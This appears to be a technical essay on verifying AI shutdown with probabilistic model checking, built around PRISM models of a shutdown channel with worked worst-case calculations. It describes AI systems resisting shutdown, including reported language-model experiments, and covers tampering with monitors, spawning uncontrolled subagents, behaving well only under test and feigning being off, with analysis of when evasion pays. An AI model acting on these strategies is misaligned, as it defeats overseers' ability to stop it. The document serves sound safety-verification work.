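# Probabilistic and cost-bounded model checking of AI shutdown

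## What it means to verify that a system can be shut down

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to compute how likely an event is or how much it costs on average, and compares the result with a stated limit. Engineers have used it on wireless protocols, security protocols and power management. For the shutdown of an AI system, one claim to check could be that the system is off within five steps after an alarm with probability at least 0.99. Another could be that the average cost accumulated between the alarm and the shutdown is below 50.

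To shut down a misbehaving system, someone or something has to notice the misbehaviour, decide to stop the system and send an order, and the order then has to work. The shutdown channel is everything between the misbehaviour and the system being off, and the overseer is the person or mechanism that can order the stop. Any part of the channel can fail or run late, so a claim that the system can be shut down includes a probability and a deadline. Verifying the claim means building a model of the channel, writing the claim in a formal language, and using a program to check whether the model satisfies it. How far the result applies to the real system depends on how good the model is.

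### Chains, choices and costs

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A small example has two states, `alarm` and `off`. At each step in `alarm`, the stop order works with probability 0.9 and the system moves to `off`; with probability 0.1 it fails and the system stays in `alarm`. The system can't leave `off`, which is called an absorbing state for that reason. Starting from `alarm`, the probability of reaching `off` is 0.9 within one step, 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 within two steps, and 0.999 within three. The system therefore just meets a requirement of "at least 0.99 within two steps".

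This toy model makes two assumptions. The first is that the next state depends only on the present one, so the tenth stop order has the same chance of working as the first, regardless of how the first nine failed. This is false if a crashed process responds to no orders, in which case the modeller needs to add a state for "process crashed". The second assumption is that time passes in discrete steps. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in their tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that a Markov chain of this type does not represent real time; one can only count transitions. Someone has to decide how many seconds a step stands for before "off within a minute" means anything in the model.

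A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which some states offer a choice of actions, each with its own transition probabilities. Suppose that in `alarm` the system can `comply`, which leads to `off` with probability 0.9, or `stall`, which leads there with probability 0.2. The model contains no probability for choosing one action over the other. Kwiatkowska and Parker say such choices can represent an environment whose behaviour nobody has measured, components running in parallel, or a controller that steers the system. In a shutdown model, the choice may belong to the overseer, who picks which order to send, or to the system, if it can affect whether it is stopped.

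A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Fixing a policy removes the open choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which shutdown has a single probability. The probability that the system is off within two steps is 0.99 under "always comply", 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 under "always stall", and 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 under "stall once, then comply". The last policy needs memory because it acts differently in the same state depending on what happened before. Because the probability of shutdown depends on the policy, a requirement must specify which policies count, usually by bounding the lowest or highest probability.

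A cost structure assigns numbers to states or actions, and these numbers add up along a run. They are called "rewards" in the literature and the tools, even when they represent damage or delay. If every step in `alarm` costs 10, "always comply" has an expected cost of about 11.1, because it needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 steps on average. "Always stall" needs five steps on average and has an expected cost of 50, so it only just misses a limit of "below 50", but its probability of meeting the two-step deadline is far below 0.99. The deadline and the average cost measure different things, so a channel can come close to meeting one requirement and fall far short of the other.

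### From possible to probable enough

Model checking is older than its probabilistic form, and the older form offers a shutdown requirement that needs no numbers at all. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed in 1981, treats the future as a tree of possible paths. Its formulas pair a quantifier over paths (A for all paths, E for at least one) with a temporal operator (F for "at some point", G for "at every point"). The requirement is

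`AG EF off`

From every state that the system can reach, some path leads to `off`.

The formula rules out any model in which a path leads into `lost`, an absorbing state where the system runs on hardware that the overseer cannot reach. Checking the formula requires knowing only which transitions can happen, not how often they do.

If we change the 0.9 in the first chain to 0.000001, the formula is still true, because it only requires that a path to shutdown exists, however unlikely. But the probability of being off within five steps is now about 0.000005, and the average wait is a million steps, or about eleven and a half days at one second per step.

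Any Markov chain that has finitely many states and satisfies `AG EF off` eventually shuts down with probability 1, and so does this one. Since every reachable state has some path to `off`, there is a number of steps n and a probability p above zero such that, from any reachable state, the chain reaches `off` within n steps with probability at least p. The chance that it fails to reach `off` in k successive blocks of n steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The formula does not specify when shutdown happens.

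The weakness is worse in an MDP. If we replace `stall` with `refuse`, an action that keeps the system in `alarm` with certainty, `AG EF off` remains true because a path through `comply` exists at every point. But under the policy "always refuse", the probability of ever reaching `off` is zero. The `E` in the formula requires only that a path exist, even if only the system being shut down can choose it, which is a concern when that system may act against its own shutdown.

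`AG EF off` can also be too strict. It is false for a chain that goes from `alarm` to `off` with probability 0.999999999 and to `lost` with probability one in a billion, just as it is for a channel that loses the system half the time. Requiring all paths to reach `off` (`AF off`) doesn't help. Even the first chain fails that test, because it has one infinite path on which every order fails, although that path has probability zero.

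What one wants is a requirement with a dial on it. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson supplied it in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994), with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It replaces the quantifiers A and E with an operator P that carries a bound:

`P>=0.99 [ F<=5 off ]`

This means that the probability of reaching `off` within five steps is at least 0.99. A PCTL formula describes states and is built from labels such as `off`, the connectives "and" and "not", and expressions of the form P⋈p [ψ], where ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is the threshold, and ψ describes a path. ψ can be X φ (φ holds in the next state), φ₁ U φ₂ (φ₁ holds until φ₂ does), or the same "until" with a limit on the number of steps; F φ abbreviates "true until φ". A state satisfies P⋈p [ψ] exactly when the total probability of the paths that start there and satisfy ψ meets the bound ⋈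 p. Writing `P=?` in place of the bound gives the probability itself. A later extension adds an operator R for expected cost, so the second claim from the opening becomes `R<50 [ F off ]`.

The requirement `P>0 [ F off ]` is equivalent to the old one, `EF off`. As Kwiatkowska and Parker note, a PCTL "until" formula with the bound "greater than 0" is equivalent to the CTL formula that some path satisfies the "until". `P>=1 [ F off ]` is slightly weaker than `AF off`. This is useful because the first chain can then satisfy the probabilistic formula even though every order fails on one path, since that path has probability zero.

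A PCTL check of a shutdown deadline needs the probability of each transition, whereas `AG EF off` needs only a list of possible transitions. The PCTL verdict can therefore change if a probability entered as 0.9 should have been 0.8.

### PRISM and Storm

Two programs do most of this work. PRISM takes in a model and one or more properties. The model is a text file in PRISM's own language, in which variables hold the state and each command gives a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. With `x=0` for `alarm` and `x=1` for `off`, the first chain needs two commands:

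```
[] x=0 -> 0.9:(x'=1) + 0.1:(x'=0);
[] x=1 -> (x'=1);
```

Besides Markov chains and MDPs, PRISM handles models with continuous time and models in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Its property language includes CTL, PCTL and costs, so one can check `AG EF off` and a numerical requirement on the same model and compare the results. PRISM returns true or false if the property has a threshold, and a number if it has a question mark instead.

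Storm, the other program, works in much the same way. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes the workflow. The user supplies a model, for instance in PRISM's language, and a property in PCTL, and Storm returns a verdict of satisfied or violated, together with the probability.

Neither tool relies mainly on simulation, though PRISM includes a simulator for approximate answers. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts simulation, which estimates a probability from sampled paths, with Storm, which computes it on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. The difference matters most for rare failures. If a shutdown fails once in a million runs, ten thousand simulated runs will show no failure about 99 times in 100. The computed probability includes the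 failure, provided that the modeller put it into the model.

### The demand for a quantitative guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The verifier must show that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model", using either a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The specification should encode the risk that society is willing to accept, and the world model should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution.

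They argue against relying on tests alone because people who attack a system to find its flaws can miss serious ones, and because test results carry over only as far as deployment resembles the test. Testing fails altogether if the system can recognise the test environment and behaves well only there. An overseer therefore learns little from a shutdown drill if the system can distinguish it from a real shutdown.

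Probabilistic model checking of a shutdown channel fits the scheme closely. The MDP is the world model, the PCTL formula is the specification (Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as a candidate language), and PRISM or Storm is the verifier. Shutdown is also relatively easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of specification to words like "harm", which have disputed edge cases and depend on a great many facts about the world. Whether a process is running on a known machine is far easier to define, although "off" gets harder to define once copies could exist elsewhere.

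The guarantee therefore depends on the world model, the part of the proposal most open to attack. The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can represent its own uncertainty; that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit; and that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous. The second reply is sound, but the third is weaker because the accurate model might exist only inside the system that the overseer is trying to stop. A shutdown channel is easier to model than the whole world because it is much smaller. But the definition requires completeness, so the model must include every way in which the system could interfere with the channel, and it is hard to be sure that none is missing. Where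 human behaviour is too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving it unspecified and requiring the guarantee to hold for every behaviour in a given set. An MDP allows the same treatment of the system's own choices.

### Practice with language-model agents

Very little of this work has been applied to the agents now in use, which are mostly large language models (LLMs) that choose and carry out sequences of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey whose main search ran in May 2026, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for such agents. Thirteen were based on temporal logic and one on probabilistic models. The survey reports that none of the 38 applied PRISM-style PCTL model checking to LLM agent plans.

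The survey found PCTL checking of an agent's behaviour while it runs, but found no one checking an agent's plan this way before it runs. The one probabilistic study, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's past behaviour. As the agent runs, the monitor uses PRISM to compute the PCTL probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability drops below a threshold. In household tasks, a version that adds a warning to the agent's prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the task completion that the agent achieved without a monitor. A stricter version that halts the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion more.

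The survey's finding of "none" also applies only to the 38 studies it reviewed. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. One describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and checks that MDP with probabilistic model checking.

Gross and colleagues, whose work is also not among the 38, come closer to checking a system in advance. Their tool gives a language model each reachable state of a small MDP as a text prompt, treats the reply as an action, and passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. They test it on toy tasks (crossing a frozen lake, driving a taxi without running out of fuel, trading a stock). The method requires the language model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time and to use no memory of earlier steps. It therefore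 can't handle a system that stalls once and then complies unless the modeller includes the history in the state.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses probabilistic Datalog, a logic-programming language, instead of PCTL to bound the probability that an agent breaks a given rule. It assumes that the agent's tools fail independently of anything an attacker does. The same assumption is not justified for stop orders in a shutdown model if the system receiving them can make them fail.

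## Building a model of the shutdown channel

Whoever models a shutdown channel has to choose the states, label the ones that count as off, and decide who makes each choice and which other events get probabilities. PRISM and Storm don't check any of these decisions against the real system. If one is wrong, the tool's answer will be correct for the model but may not hold for the real channel.

### A channel with four states

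Take an AI system that has begun to misbehave. The model has four states:

- `fault`: the system is misbehaving and the overseer hasn't noticed.
- `alarm`: the overseer has noticed and sends one stop order per step.
- `off`: the system has stopped.
- `lost`: the channel no longer works and the system is still running.

A state should record whatever affects the probability of what happens next. The system may be doing the same thing in `fault` and `alarm`, but stop orders go out only in `alarm`, so the model needs both states. The states `off` and `lost` are absorbing. This is pessimistic about `lost`, since an overseer might regain control by cutting the power to a building, and optimistic about `off`, since somebody might restart the system.

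The probabilities in this model are invented. In `fault`, the system can choose `carry_on` or `interfere`. If it chooses `carry_on`, the overseer notices the misbehaviour with probability 0.2, and nothing changes with probability 0.8. If it chooses `interfere`, it tampers with the channel. Tampering leaves traces, so the overseer notices with probability 0.5. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, and the channel is then `lost`. With probability 0.45, the system stays in `fault`. In `alarm`, a stop order works with probability 0.9. With probability 0.09 it fails harmlessly and the overseer tries again. With probability 0.01 it leads to `lost`, for instance because the order kills the remote-control software but leaves the system running.

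In PRISM's language the model looks like this:

```
mdp

module channel
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 fault, 1 alarm, 2 off, 3 lost

  [carry_on]  s=0 -> 0.2:(s'=1) + 0.8:(s'=0);
  [interfere] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=3) + 0.45:(s'=0);
  [stop]      s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.09:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  []          s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "fault" = (s=0);
label "alarm" = (s=1);
label "off"   = (s=2);
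label "lost"  = (s=3);
```

The names in square brackets identify the actions, and `true` in the last command means that nothing changes. The labels are names that the requirements can refer to. PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't add up to one, which catches typing errors but not wrong probabilities that still add up to one.

Two commands apply when `s=0`, and the system can choose between them only because the model's first line is `mdp`. If that line is `dtmc`, for a discrete-time Markov chain, PRISM picks each applicable command with equal probability. The system in `fault` then moves to `alarm` with probability 0.35 and to `lost` with probability 0.025, because it decides at random at every step whether to sabotage its overseer. PRISM displays a warning, because overlapping commands in a Markov chain are often a mistake.

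This model deliberately fixes the overseer's behaviour, so only the system makes choices. When PRISM checks a threshold on an MDP, it considers every possible way of making the choices, regardless of who makes them in reality. If the overseer could choose between a stop request and a forced kill, the lowest probability of shutdown would come from a policy in which the overseer picks whichever one helps the system avoid shutdown. If the overseer's choice matters, the modeller needs a stochastic game, a model in which two players have separate policies.

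A policy in an MDP also sees the exact state, so it can tell `fault` from `alarm` even if the real system can't detect whether anyone has noticed the fault. This assumption is cautious, because a policy with less information can't do more harm. It also avoids models with hidden states, for which some basic questions are undecidable.

The model assigns a probability to each event that nobody chooses, and one probability often covers several pieces of equipment. The 0.2 for detection might represent one monitor or five. If two monitors each catch a given step of misbehaviour with probability 0.2, together they catch it with probability 0.36 if they fail independently, but only 0.2 if they miss the same things. A modeller who writes one PRISM module per monitor and synchronises them gets 0.36, because PRISM multiplies the probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI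 Agents* computes an upper bound on the probability of rule-breaking that holds whatever the correlation between the detectors. In the shutdown example, the cautious choice is to give the detectors a single joint probability.

### A free choice or a frequency

The model leaves open whether the system carries on or interferes. The modeller could instead watch the system, count how often it interferes, and enter the count as a probability. Suppose it interferes in one step out of ten. The two commands for `fault` then collapse into one, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain:

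```
[] s=0 -> 0.23:(s'=1) + 0.005:(s'=3) + 0.765:(s'=0);
```

The most consequential decision in the model is whether the system interferes at a set frequency or by free choice. If it interferes at a set frequency, the probability that it disables the channel before the overseer notices anything is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.23), or about 0.02. If it chooses freely, that probability depends on its policy. It is zero for a system that always carries on and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09, for one that always interferes, and a safety requirement has to hold for both.

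ProbGuard, the monitor that learns a Markov chain from an agent's past behaviour, estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies. In one household example, when the agent was in the kitchen and the stove was off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, so Wang and colleagues set the probability to 31/184. The chain does not distinguish the agent's decisions from changes in its environment.

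The argument for using frequencies is that they describe the system people actually run. The worst case may describe a saboteur that nobody has built, and an overseer who designs for one may make the channel much stronger than the real system needs.

A frequency measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A prompt that put shutdown above every other instruction brought Grok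 4 down to 2% as well. Thorstad reasonably takes these results as grounds to doubt that resistance to shutdown is widespread. For a modeller, they also mean that the value of `interfere` for the same language model could be anything from 0.02 to about 0.9, depending on a few sentences in the prompt.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) logged a well-behaved agent in a simulated file system and computed a risk bound of zero, which applied only to that agent. An adversarial controller with the same tools caused harm with probability 1.00.

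Free choice is therefore the better default for anything a system might do to avoid being stopped, while a frequency is fine for a network outage or a hung process, which isn't aimed at any outcome. (Whether a deliberate act has a probability at all is disputed.) If the worst case looks too harsh, the modeller can restrict the system's choices instead of replacing them with probabilities. For example, if the real channel locks the system out after three detected attempts at tampering, a counter in the model can remove `interfere` after the third and leave the remaining choices free.

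The "worst case" is the worst that the system can do using the actions in the model file. The running example covers every way of mixing `carry_on` and `interfere`, including policies that depend on the whole history. It does not cover a system that persuades the overseer to ignore the alarm, because no command in the file describes that.

Gross and colleagues take each choice from the language model's replies, so their tool needs a rule for replies that name no valid action. One option is to substitute a default action. In a shutdown model, the choice of default could determine the result of the check, because a default of `comply` counts every invalid reply as compliance.

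### Obeying and being off

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a shutdown problem as a path through five variables. The AI first makes a decision that can influence the human (D₁). The human then requests a shutdown or doesn't (H), and the AI decides whether to obey (D₂). S is whether the AI has shut down, and U is the human's utility. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new chat window and continue there.

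D₂ and S are separate variables because a system can stay on after obeying or go off after disobeying. If the AI used D₁ to create subagents that take no orders, obeying at D₂ doesn't shut them down, and the system is off under S only when the subagents are off too. A human who unplugs a robot, however, turns it off regardless of D₂.

To turn this into an MDP, the modeller makes D₁ and D₂ choices, and gives H and S probabilities that depend on what came before. (Carey and Everitt themselves treat the human's request as something that happens with some probability, not as a decision to optimise.) U becomes a reward. With invented numbers, and with `t` equal to 1 once the human has asked for a shutdown, 2 when the system is off and 3 when it runs on, the core of the model is:

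```
[respect]    t=0 -> 0.9:(t'=1) + 0.1:(t'=3);
[manipulate] t=0 -> 0.2:(t'=1) + 0.8:(t'=3);
[obey]       t=1 -> 0.99:(t'=2) + 0.01:(t'=3);
[ignore]     t=1 -> (t'=3);
```

If a human has access to the plug, the last line changes so that `ignore` also leads to 2 with some probability. If D₁ can create subagents, the modeller has to split the state `t=1` into one version with subagents and one without, because `obey` has a different chance of success in each.

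The four-state channel is a plug-pulling shutdown problem. The choice between `carry_on` and `interfere` is D₁, and the stop order in `alarm` is H. There is no D₂, because the order acts on the machine directly and the system has no chance to comply or resist. If the real stop order is a message that the system reads and acts on, the model is wrong, and `alarm` needs a choice between complying and resisting. Carey and Everitt study a single round, which they describe as a snapshot of a longer interaction. At each moment, D₂ is the current decision and D₁ is everything the AI decided earlier. An MDP can represent all the rounds in one model, which is why `fault` loops back to itself.

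Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, where H=0 means that the human requests a shutdown and S=0 means that the system shuts down. The "do" means that someone sets H from outside, so the condition covers what would happen if the human asked, even in cases where the human never would. In the four-state channel, the corresponding question starts from `alarm` instead of `fault`. An obedient system can still be dangerous if it ensures that the human never asks, so Carey and Everitt add the condition that the human requests a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue has lower expected utility than stopping it. The step from `fault` to `alarm` in the example is a cruder version of this condition.

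### Thornley's button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a smaller model to work out when an agent would tamper with its own shutdown button. In what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three actions. If it leaves the button alone, humans press it with probability g. If it tries to prevent the pressing, the probability falls to f, and if it tries to cause the pressing, the probability rises to h. Afterwards either someone has pressed the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody has and it continues. The framework already has states, actions and discrete steps, so the translation is almost mechanical:

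```
const double f;
const double g;
const double h;

[leave]   s=0 -> g:(s'=1) + 1-g:(s'=2);
[prevent] s=0 -> f:(s'=1) + 1-f:(s'=2);
[cause]   s=0 -> h:(s'=1) + 1-h:(s'=2);
```

Here 1 means pressed and 2 means unpressed. The user supplies f, g and h when running the model, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1.

Thornley stresses that his probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. This suits his aim of predicting what the agent will choose, but it doesn't carry over to an overseer, who needs the actual probabilities. The agent can be wrong even about whether an action raises or lowers a probability. For example, a system in `fault` might tamper because it believes that tampering lowers its chance of being caught, when the traces it leaves raise that chance from 0.2 to 0.5. In Thornley's terms, the system is trying to prevent the button from being pressed but is making the press more likely.

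His model also has no counterpart to `lost`. If an agent faced the same shutdown-influencing state at every step and f were above zero, it would eventually shut down with probability 1, even if it resisted every time. In the running example, `interfere` is dangerous because it has a 0.05 chance of an outcome that no later button press can undo.

Thornley's first theorem offers another way to settle the system's choice. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed reliably tries to prevent the pressing. A modeller who accepted those conditions and knew the agent's preference could delete the other two commands. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject the condition that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Leaving the choice free avoids this dispute, because the worst case already includes an agent that always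 chooses `prevent`.

### From a transcript to a few facts

The example so far has simple states, but the state of an LLM agent is its whole transcript, including every prompt, tool call and reply, and nobody can list all possible transcripts. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "holds write capability" or "an irreversible call has executed". Transcripts that agree on every predicate count as the same state. Baheri and Wei also sort the agent's tool calls into a finite number of types.

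Three predicates are enough for the shutdown example: whether the system is running, whether the overseer can reach the machine, and whether the overseer has noticed the misbehaviour. If the system isn't running, the state is `off`. If it is running on a machine that the overseer can't reach, the state is `lost`. Otherwise the state is `alarm` or `fault`, depending on the third predicate. In general, n predicates give at most 2ⁿ states, and often far fewer, because many combinations can't occur or don't need separate states.

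The model relies on the Markov assumption, which says that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current predicates and the action, not on the rest of the transcript. Suppose that the system's first attempt at tampering switches off one of two activity logs. The overseer is now less likely to notice anything, but all three predicates have the same values as before, so the model still uses the old probabilities. Adding a fourth predicate, "both logs are working", fixes this. Actions can also be defined too broadly. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the monitor's configuration are both "delete" calls, and the model has to distinguish them if their consequences differ.

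This assumption is much easier to satisfy when the model treats the agent's action as a free choice. Baheri and Wei let the agent use the entire transcript when it picks an action, and require only that the environment's response depend on nothing beyond the predicates and the action. That is plausible for a file system, where a delete command has the same effect whatever conversation came before it. A model built on frequencies also requires the agent's own decisions to follow fixed probabilities given the predicates. An LLM agent that has just read a message about its replacement may behave quite differently from one that hasn't, and unless a predicate records the message, the frequency averages over the two cases.

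Logs can be used to detect an inadequate set of predicates. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state in their simulated file system depended on the previous state as well as on the current state and action. They found no such dependence in the 15 state–action pairs with enough data. When they deleted the predicate that recorded whether the agent had obtained confirmation for its task, they found it in 4 of 7 pairs. They note that the test can show that a set of predicates is inadequate but can't prove that one is adequate. It covers only one earlier step and only situations that appear in the logs.

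They also calculate the effect of a small violation. Let η be the largest difference between the next-step probabilities of two transcripts that share the same predicates, summed over the possible next states. Over T steps, the bound on the probability of harm rises by at most Tη/2. With η = 0.01 and ten steps, that is 0.05. A requirement of 0.99 allows a failure probability of only 0.01, so even a slight dependence on history could add five times the allowed amount.

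### Are there too many states?

PRISM needs an explicit model of the state space. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AgentAssay* that building one is infeasible for LLM agents because natural language makes the space effectively infinite. He proposes instead running the agent repeatedly and returning a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

Bhardwaj is right about transcripts, but the shutdown model doesn't contain any. ProbGuard, which learns a chain over predicates, shows that such models can be built from the records of real agents. Dantas and colleagues call learning a chain from recorded runs and checking it in PRISM a feasible next step. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) comes closer to the case Bhardwaj discusses by representing a language model's text output itself as a Markov chain in PRISM's language. A shutdown channel doesn't need this, because most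 of it consists of monitors, operators and process managers, and the language model's decisions can be represented as a free choice, with no model of how it makes them.

Testing for this level of reliability requires many runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, at $5 to $15 for each complex run on a frontier model. Much of his work is about reducing that cost. Concluding with 95% confidence that a shutdown fails less than once in a hundred attempts takes 299 runs without a failure. Even then, the runs measure how often the system resisted during testing, and this frequency has the same weaknesses as any other.

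The reply answers only part of the objection. A person chooses the predicates and may overlook a relevant fact, because nobody can list every possible transcript. In a shutdown channel, this matters most for `lost`, because there is no complete list of the ways to disable monitors and process managers, although the tools themselves are documented.

### Halts that always work and systems that come back

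Many models simply assume that a halt succeeds. Thornley's agent shuts down as soon as someone presses the button, and the certificate that Baheri and Wei compute rests on a halt command that always works. In the running example the same assumption would replace the third command with

```
[stop] s=1 -> (s'=2);
```

From `alarm`, the probability of reaching `off` is now 1. In the original model it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.989. A requirement that the system eventually be off with probability at least 0.99 once the overseer has noticed therefore passes in the simplified model and fails in the original. Sending more orders doesn't help, because although a retry can recover from a harmless failure (probability 0.09), it carries the same 0.01 risk of a permanent one. The simplification could also misdirect repairs, because with a perfect halt only what happens in `fault` can be improved,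 so an engineer would spend the budget on better monitors and leave the faulty stop order unrepaired.

The label `off` can also hide the difference between a temporary and a permanent shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has a small model of a robot with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The destroyed state is absorbing, but the paused state isn't, because the human can release the pause. The robot decides which buttons to enable, and over a range of parameter values it enables only the pause button. If a modeller labelled both states `off`, that robot would pass a shutdown check even though nobody could turn it off permanently.

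A small change to the running example shows how far this can go. Suppose that `off` really means a stopped process on a server that restarts failed processes, with probability 0.001 per step, and that the restarted system misbehaves as before:

```
[] s=2 -> 0.001:(s'=0) + 0.999:(s'=2);
[] s=3 -> true;
```

The probability of reaching `off` is unchanged, because "eventually off" depends only on the first visit. But every restart sends the system through `fault` and `alarm` again, with a chance of at least 1 in 91 of ending in `lost`. With probability 1 it eventually ends there, so the probability that it goes off and stays off is zero. Even a system that never interferes shuts down successfully only 90 times on average before the overseer loses it.

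The modeller can prevent this by giving the paused or restartable condition its own state and reserving `off` for permanent shutdown. If copies are possible, the model also needs a variable for them, and the label becomes something like `s=2 & !copy`, in line with Carey and Everitt's rule about subagents. The label should describe the system's actual state rather than what the overseer's screen shows, because a system pretending to be off looks the same on the screen as one that has stopped.

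## Writing the probability requirement

A probability requirement on the four-state channel needs a threshold, a starting state and usually a deadline. Because the system makes choices in `fault`, it must also be clear which policies the requirement covers. These three formulas are typical:

```
P>=0.95 [ F "off" ]
P>=0.95 [ F<=5 "off" ]
P>=0.95 [ !"lost" U "off" ]
```

The first sets no deadline, and the second allows five steps. The third uses "until", so a run counts only if it reaches `off` without passing through `lost`.

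In the four-state channel, the first and third formulas always agree because no transition leaves `lost`. They would differ if the overseer in the model could regain control by cutting the building's power. `F "off"` would then count runs in which the system was out of control before the overseer cut the power, but the "until" formula would not. "Until" can also express the order of two events. For example, `!"alarm" U "lost"` describes the runs in which the channel breaks before the overseer notices anything.

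### Which policies count

The system has no choices in `alarm`, so the probability of eventually reaching `off` from there is still 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989.

From `fault`, the probability of ending in `off` depends on the policy. A system that always carries on reaches `alarm` with probability 1, so it ends in `off` with probability 0.989. A system that always interferes reaches `alarm` with probability 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909 and then `off` with probability 0.989, which gives 0.899 overall. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, note that without a deadline, some policy that picks one fixed action in each state achieves the lowest probability of reaching a target, and another such policy achieves the highest. This model has only two such policies, so Pmin is 0.899 and Pmax is 0.989, even when policies can use memory or randomness.

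Forejt and colleagues define a state as satisfying P≥p [ψ] if the probability of ψ is at least p under every policy. The requirement therefore holds exactly when Pmin is at least p. For an upper bound such as P≤p, the tool compares p with Pmax instead.

In `fault`, some policies give a probability below 0.95 and others give a higher one. `P>=0.95 [ F "off" ]` and `P<0.95 [ F "off" ]` are therefore both false, since neither holds for every policy. To check whether at least one policy reaches 0.95, the modeller negates the second formula to get `!P<0.95 [ F "off" ]`, which is true here because "always carry on" reaches 0.989.

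*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes verification, which checks that a requirement holds under every policy, from synthesis, which looks for one policy that meets it. If an engineer could fix the choice in `fault` in advance, the task would be synthesis, and the model would meet a requirement that the probability of shutdown be at least 0.95. The model fails that requirement under verification, which is the right task if the system makes the choice itself. A report that gives "the probability of shutdown" for an MDP as 0.989 is therefore incomplete, because that figure assumes the system never tampers. PRISM requires the user to specify the minimum or maximum probability by writing `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`.

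### Deadlines change the worst policy

A deadline of five steps lowers Pmin at `fault` from 0.899 to 0.574. The worst policy is now "always carry on", which was the best one without a deadline.

The calculation works backwards from the deadline. Let a(k) be the probability of reaching `off` from `alarm` within k steps, and f(k) the lowest such probability from `fault`. Both are zero for k = 0, and for larger k

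a(k) = 0.9 + 0.09 · a(k−1)

f(k) = min{ 0.2 · a(k−1) + 0.8 · f(k−1), 0.5 · a(k−1) + 0.45 · f(k−1) }

The first expression inside the braces is for `carry_on` and the second is for `interfere`. The values of a(1) to a(4) are 0.9, 0.981, 0.9883 and 0.9889. The first expression is smaller at every step up to the fifth, and f(1) to f(5) are 0, 0.18, 0.340, 0.470 and 0.574.

Tampering can break the channel, but it also makes the overseer more likely to notice. Over a short period, a system is more likely to stay on if it avoids drawing attention. The probability that the overseer shuts it down within five steps is 0.857 under "always interfere" and 0.574 under "always carry on".

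`interfere` is worse for the overseer when 0.3 · a(k−1) is less than 0.35 · f(k−1), that is, when f(k−1) exceeds six sevenths of a(k−1). Six sevenths of a(k−1) is about 0.848, f(9) is 0.819 and f(10) is 0.853, so this first happens at k = 11. The worst policy therefore interferes when eleven or more steps remain and carries on when fewer remain.

| Deadline in steps | Always carry on | Always interfere | Pmin |
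|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.450 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.857 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| 12 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| 20 | 0.974 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| none | 0.989 | 0.899 | 0.899 |

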